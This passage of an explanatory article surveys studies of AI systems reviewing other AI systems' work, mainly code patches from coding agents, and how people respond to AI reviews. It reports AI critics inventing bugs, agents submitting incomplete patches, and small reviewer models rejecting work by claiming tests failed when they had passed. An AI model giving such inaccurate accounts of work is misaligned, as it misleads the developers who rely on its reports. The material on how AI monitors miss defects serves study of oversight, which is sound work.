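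CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, and so did ordinary ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. When the code contained mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred AI-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely outperform the models. They think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews.

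Longer reviews found more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust the length. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidate reviews and picked the one with the highest value of

**s + m × h**

- **s** is another model's estimate of how highly people would rate the review.
- **h** is the number of passages the review criticises.
- **m** is a setting that rewards longer reviews.

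Raising m has much the same effect as making a human reviewer more suspicious.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than its own. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones. This division of labour is useful when the critic finds the important bugs, but it gives little protection against any it misses.

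### Checked and unchecked evidence

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether smaller or older models can review the work of stronger coding agents. They collected 411 agent trajectories and checked whether each patch, or code change, worked by running the project's official tests, which the agents hadn't seen. The only sets with faulty patches came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and totaled 213 trajectories. In the other sets, the agent had either submitted a correct patch or changed nothing.

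Of the 154 GPT-5.4 trajectories, 101 failed the tests, and 76 of those failed because the patch left something out. Reviewers given only the patch tended to miss these omissions. Llama-3.1, a small model from Meta, accepted all nine incomplete patches in one set. Providing the full trajectory didn't solve the problem either, as one reviewer that received it caught only 17% of omissions.

The researchers then gave six AI reviewers two kinds of organised evidence. The unchecked kind listed the requirements, the relevant changes and possible omissions that had not been confirmed. The checked kind included the results of the official tests. The table covers 122 GPT-5.4 trajectories, of which 90 were defective and 32 acceptable.

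| Reviewer | Defects caught, unchecked | Good work rejected, unchecked | Defects caught, checked | Good work rejected, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

(The figures in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

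With unchecked evidence, the reviewers could barely tell good patches from bad ones. Llama-3.1 rejected good patches slightly more often than bad ones. A list of possible problems seems to have made the reviewers more likely to reject any patch, good or bad. Larger models weren't consistently better.

Checked evidence improved both rates for five of the six reviewers, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the reviewers were shown the results of the same official tests that decided which patches counted as good. Anyone who has such tests can read the results directly, and Guo and colleagues recommend applying a fixed rule when the evidence is clear. In a separate set of correct patches, some small models rejected several on the grounds that the tests had failed, although the evidence showed that the tests had passed.

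Users rarely have a complete set of official tests, so the researchers also built a version that works without them:

1. Reject the work if the agent changed nothing.
2. Reject it if a program that analyses code finds an error that the patch caused.
3. Have an AI model write a test, and keep the test only if the original code fails it. Then accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
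4. Send anything still undecided to Llama-3.1, which can accept, reject or answer "uncertain".

On 121 of the trajectories, this system caught 76% of defects but rejected 66% of the good patches. If an agent produced 100 patches and 80 were good, the system would reject about 15 of the 20 bad patches and 53 of the good ones at those rates. A developer would have to recheck 68 patches, more than three-quarters of which were good.

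Most of the false rejections in the study came from step 4, where the reviewer had no decisive check. Passing a generated test was also weak evidence that a patch was good, since only 30% of the patches accepted for that reason were good, compared with 26% of all patches. Llama-3.1 is an old and small model, and a newer one might reject fewer good patches, but it would still need a test that checks the right thing.

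### What an AI reviewer can learn from the trajectory

An AI reviewer can use an agent's own record to decide what to test. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (November 2026), Luo, Gao and colleagues gave AI reviewers the kind of record that other researchers have turned into diagrams for people. One agent, while adding a feature to a data conversion program, wrote that the feature would still use any conversion rule a developer had set up. The AI reviewer tested this by setting up a rule that always returned 999. The feature returned 1, so it was ignoring the rule.

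In the main experiment, three coding agents each attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 implementations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared each implementation with a known solution and wrote 882 comments in total on what was wrong. These "synthetic references" served as the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol also reviewed the implementations without access to the known solutions, using two different coding tools. Recall is the share of the reference comments that the reviewer's comments matched, averaged over the six combinations of agent and tool.

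| What the AI reviewer received besides the project's code | Recall | Typical cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| The code change only | 23.03% | $0.36–$0.56 |
| The change and the full trajectory | 25.87% | not reported |
| The change and the messages, without commands or their output | 29.03% | $0.45–$0.60 |
| The change and a list of questions drawn from the trajectory | 30.35% | $1.13–$2.06 |

When reviewers had the full trajectory, they opened only about 10% of its text. In the best format, the reviewer first went through the trajectory and wrote down questions, each linked to the event that prompted it, then tested them against the code. Reviewers using this format wrote only about 3% more comments than those who saw the code change alone, so their better results didn't come just from commenting more. Their advantage was larger on the 51 reference comments that explained why an implementation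 had failed its task, where recall rose from 22.9% to 40.4%.

Some of the gain may come simply from knowing what the user asked for. The trajectory includes the user's request, which the reviewers who saw only the code change didn't get. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if every reviewer had the request.

The recall figures are also limited because they are measured against synthetic references, some of which may be wrong or duplicated. The known solution is only one of the acceptable ways to do each task, and reviewers got no credit for finding a problem that GPT-5.6 Sol missed when it wrote the references. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to try the same procedure on 100 code changes that people had reviewed, and it recovered about 81% of the human comments. This is good evidence that the references resemble real concerns, but not that they cover every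 problem.

Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how many of the reviewers' other comments were valid, so the experiment can't show whether the best format would save a developer time. No people took part as reviewers, so it also can't show whether a person would find more mistakes with these formats.

When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the code change alone, it caught about 16% to 17% of the mistakes in code from the same model, compared with 24% to 28% in code from the other two. Shared blind spots could explain the difference, but a stronger agent could also leave fewer and subtler mistakes.

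### How developers respond to AI reviews

Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of code in real projects. More than 95% of the AI comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. People made both kinds of comment too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. They also shared knowledge about the project, for example by pointing to an existing file as a model.

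Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that people suggested and 16.6% of those that AI agents suggested. The figure for people includes reviewers who used AI to write their comments. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 rejected AI suggestions that someone had replied to. About 29% were incorrect, and 16% were unnecessary. In another 24%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI comment may still have been useful.

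AI reviewers appear much more successful in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), but the paper measures success differently from Zhong and colleagues. Developers marked 39,061 of 54,713 AI comments (71.4%) as resolved, with rates of 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex. "Resolved" means only that someone closed the discussion, which a developer can do after fixing the code or after deciding to ignore the comment. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if similar code ended up in the finished project.

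A comment can be good even if it is left unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. The developer had accepted the advice in 114 of them, said the code was intentional in 112, and said the comment was wrong in 67. Developers didn't reply to most unresolved comments, so these discussions may not be typical.

Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included code ready to apply, compared with 64.6% of the rest. That may be because those comments were more useful, or because accepting a fix takes one click. Developers who accept fixes without reading them are relying too much on the second AI system instead of the first.

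### What the person still has to do

When a second AI system checks a response, the user has to judge a list of possible mistakes, some of them invented, instead of searching for mistakes themselves. This is usually easier because, with a specific criticism, they know where to look. It is harder when the criticism concerns something they don't understand, and they may then choose between the two AI systems by which sounds more convincing.

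The person also has to decide whether they asked for the right thing. A second model can compare the team lead's summary with the meeting transcript and flag that nobody approved the supplier, but it can't account for her absent colleague's need for a task list unless someone mentions it. Similarly, the developers who defended their code as intentional had information about the project that the AI reviewer lacked.

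A person must also be responsible for the result. In the *Mata v. Avianca* order, Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Checking the filing with a second AI system wouldn't have changed that. Gordon and colleagues warn that checking tools may make it less clear who is responsible when an error causes harm, so an employer who adds an AI reviewer should still name the person who approves the work.

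There is a good case for handing routine checks to a second AI system, because people can't read everything that AI systems now produce and miss many mistakes in what they do read. An AI review of a code change takes a few minutes and costs a dollar or two at most. Even a review that finds only a quarter of the problems can be worthwhile if the person would have found fewer without it.

Automated checking is easiest to justify when the question has a definite answer. Hicks describes a free service that compares legal citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags those it can't find. It would have flagged Schwartz's fake citations, and it searches records instead of relying on a model's judgment. But it can't check whether a real case supports the argument. Someone has to read the case for that, and a lawyer who knows the client has to judge whether the argument helps them.

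People who use a second AI system as a checker may stop checking whatever it doesn't flag, as people did when a tool highlighted only some of the faults in a spreadsheet. Gordon and colleagues also worry that people who rely on checking tools will lose the ability to judge sources for themselves. False alarms can cause the opposite problem, because a developer who has to dismiss warnings on 53 good patches to find 15 real defects may start dismissing every warning.

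How serious these problems are depends on how often the checker misses real mistakes and how often it flags correct text. A user can estimate both rates by planting mistakes, as the CriticGPT team did. The team lead could take ten summaries she has already checked thoroughly, plant one mistake in each of five, and give all ten to the second model. If it finds four of the planted mistakes and flags one of the untouched summaries, it is probably worth using for mistakes of that kind. One of the five should be an omission, because a checker that catches every wrong name may still miss a decision that was left out.
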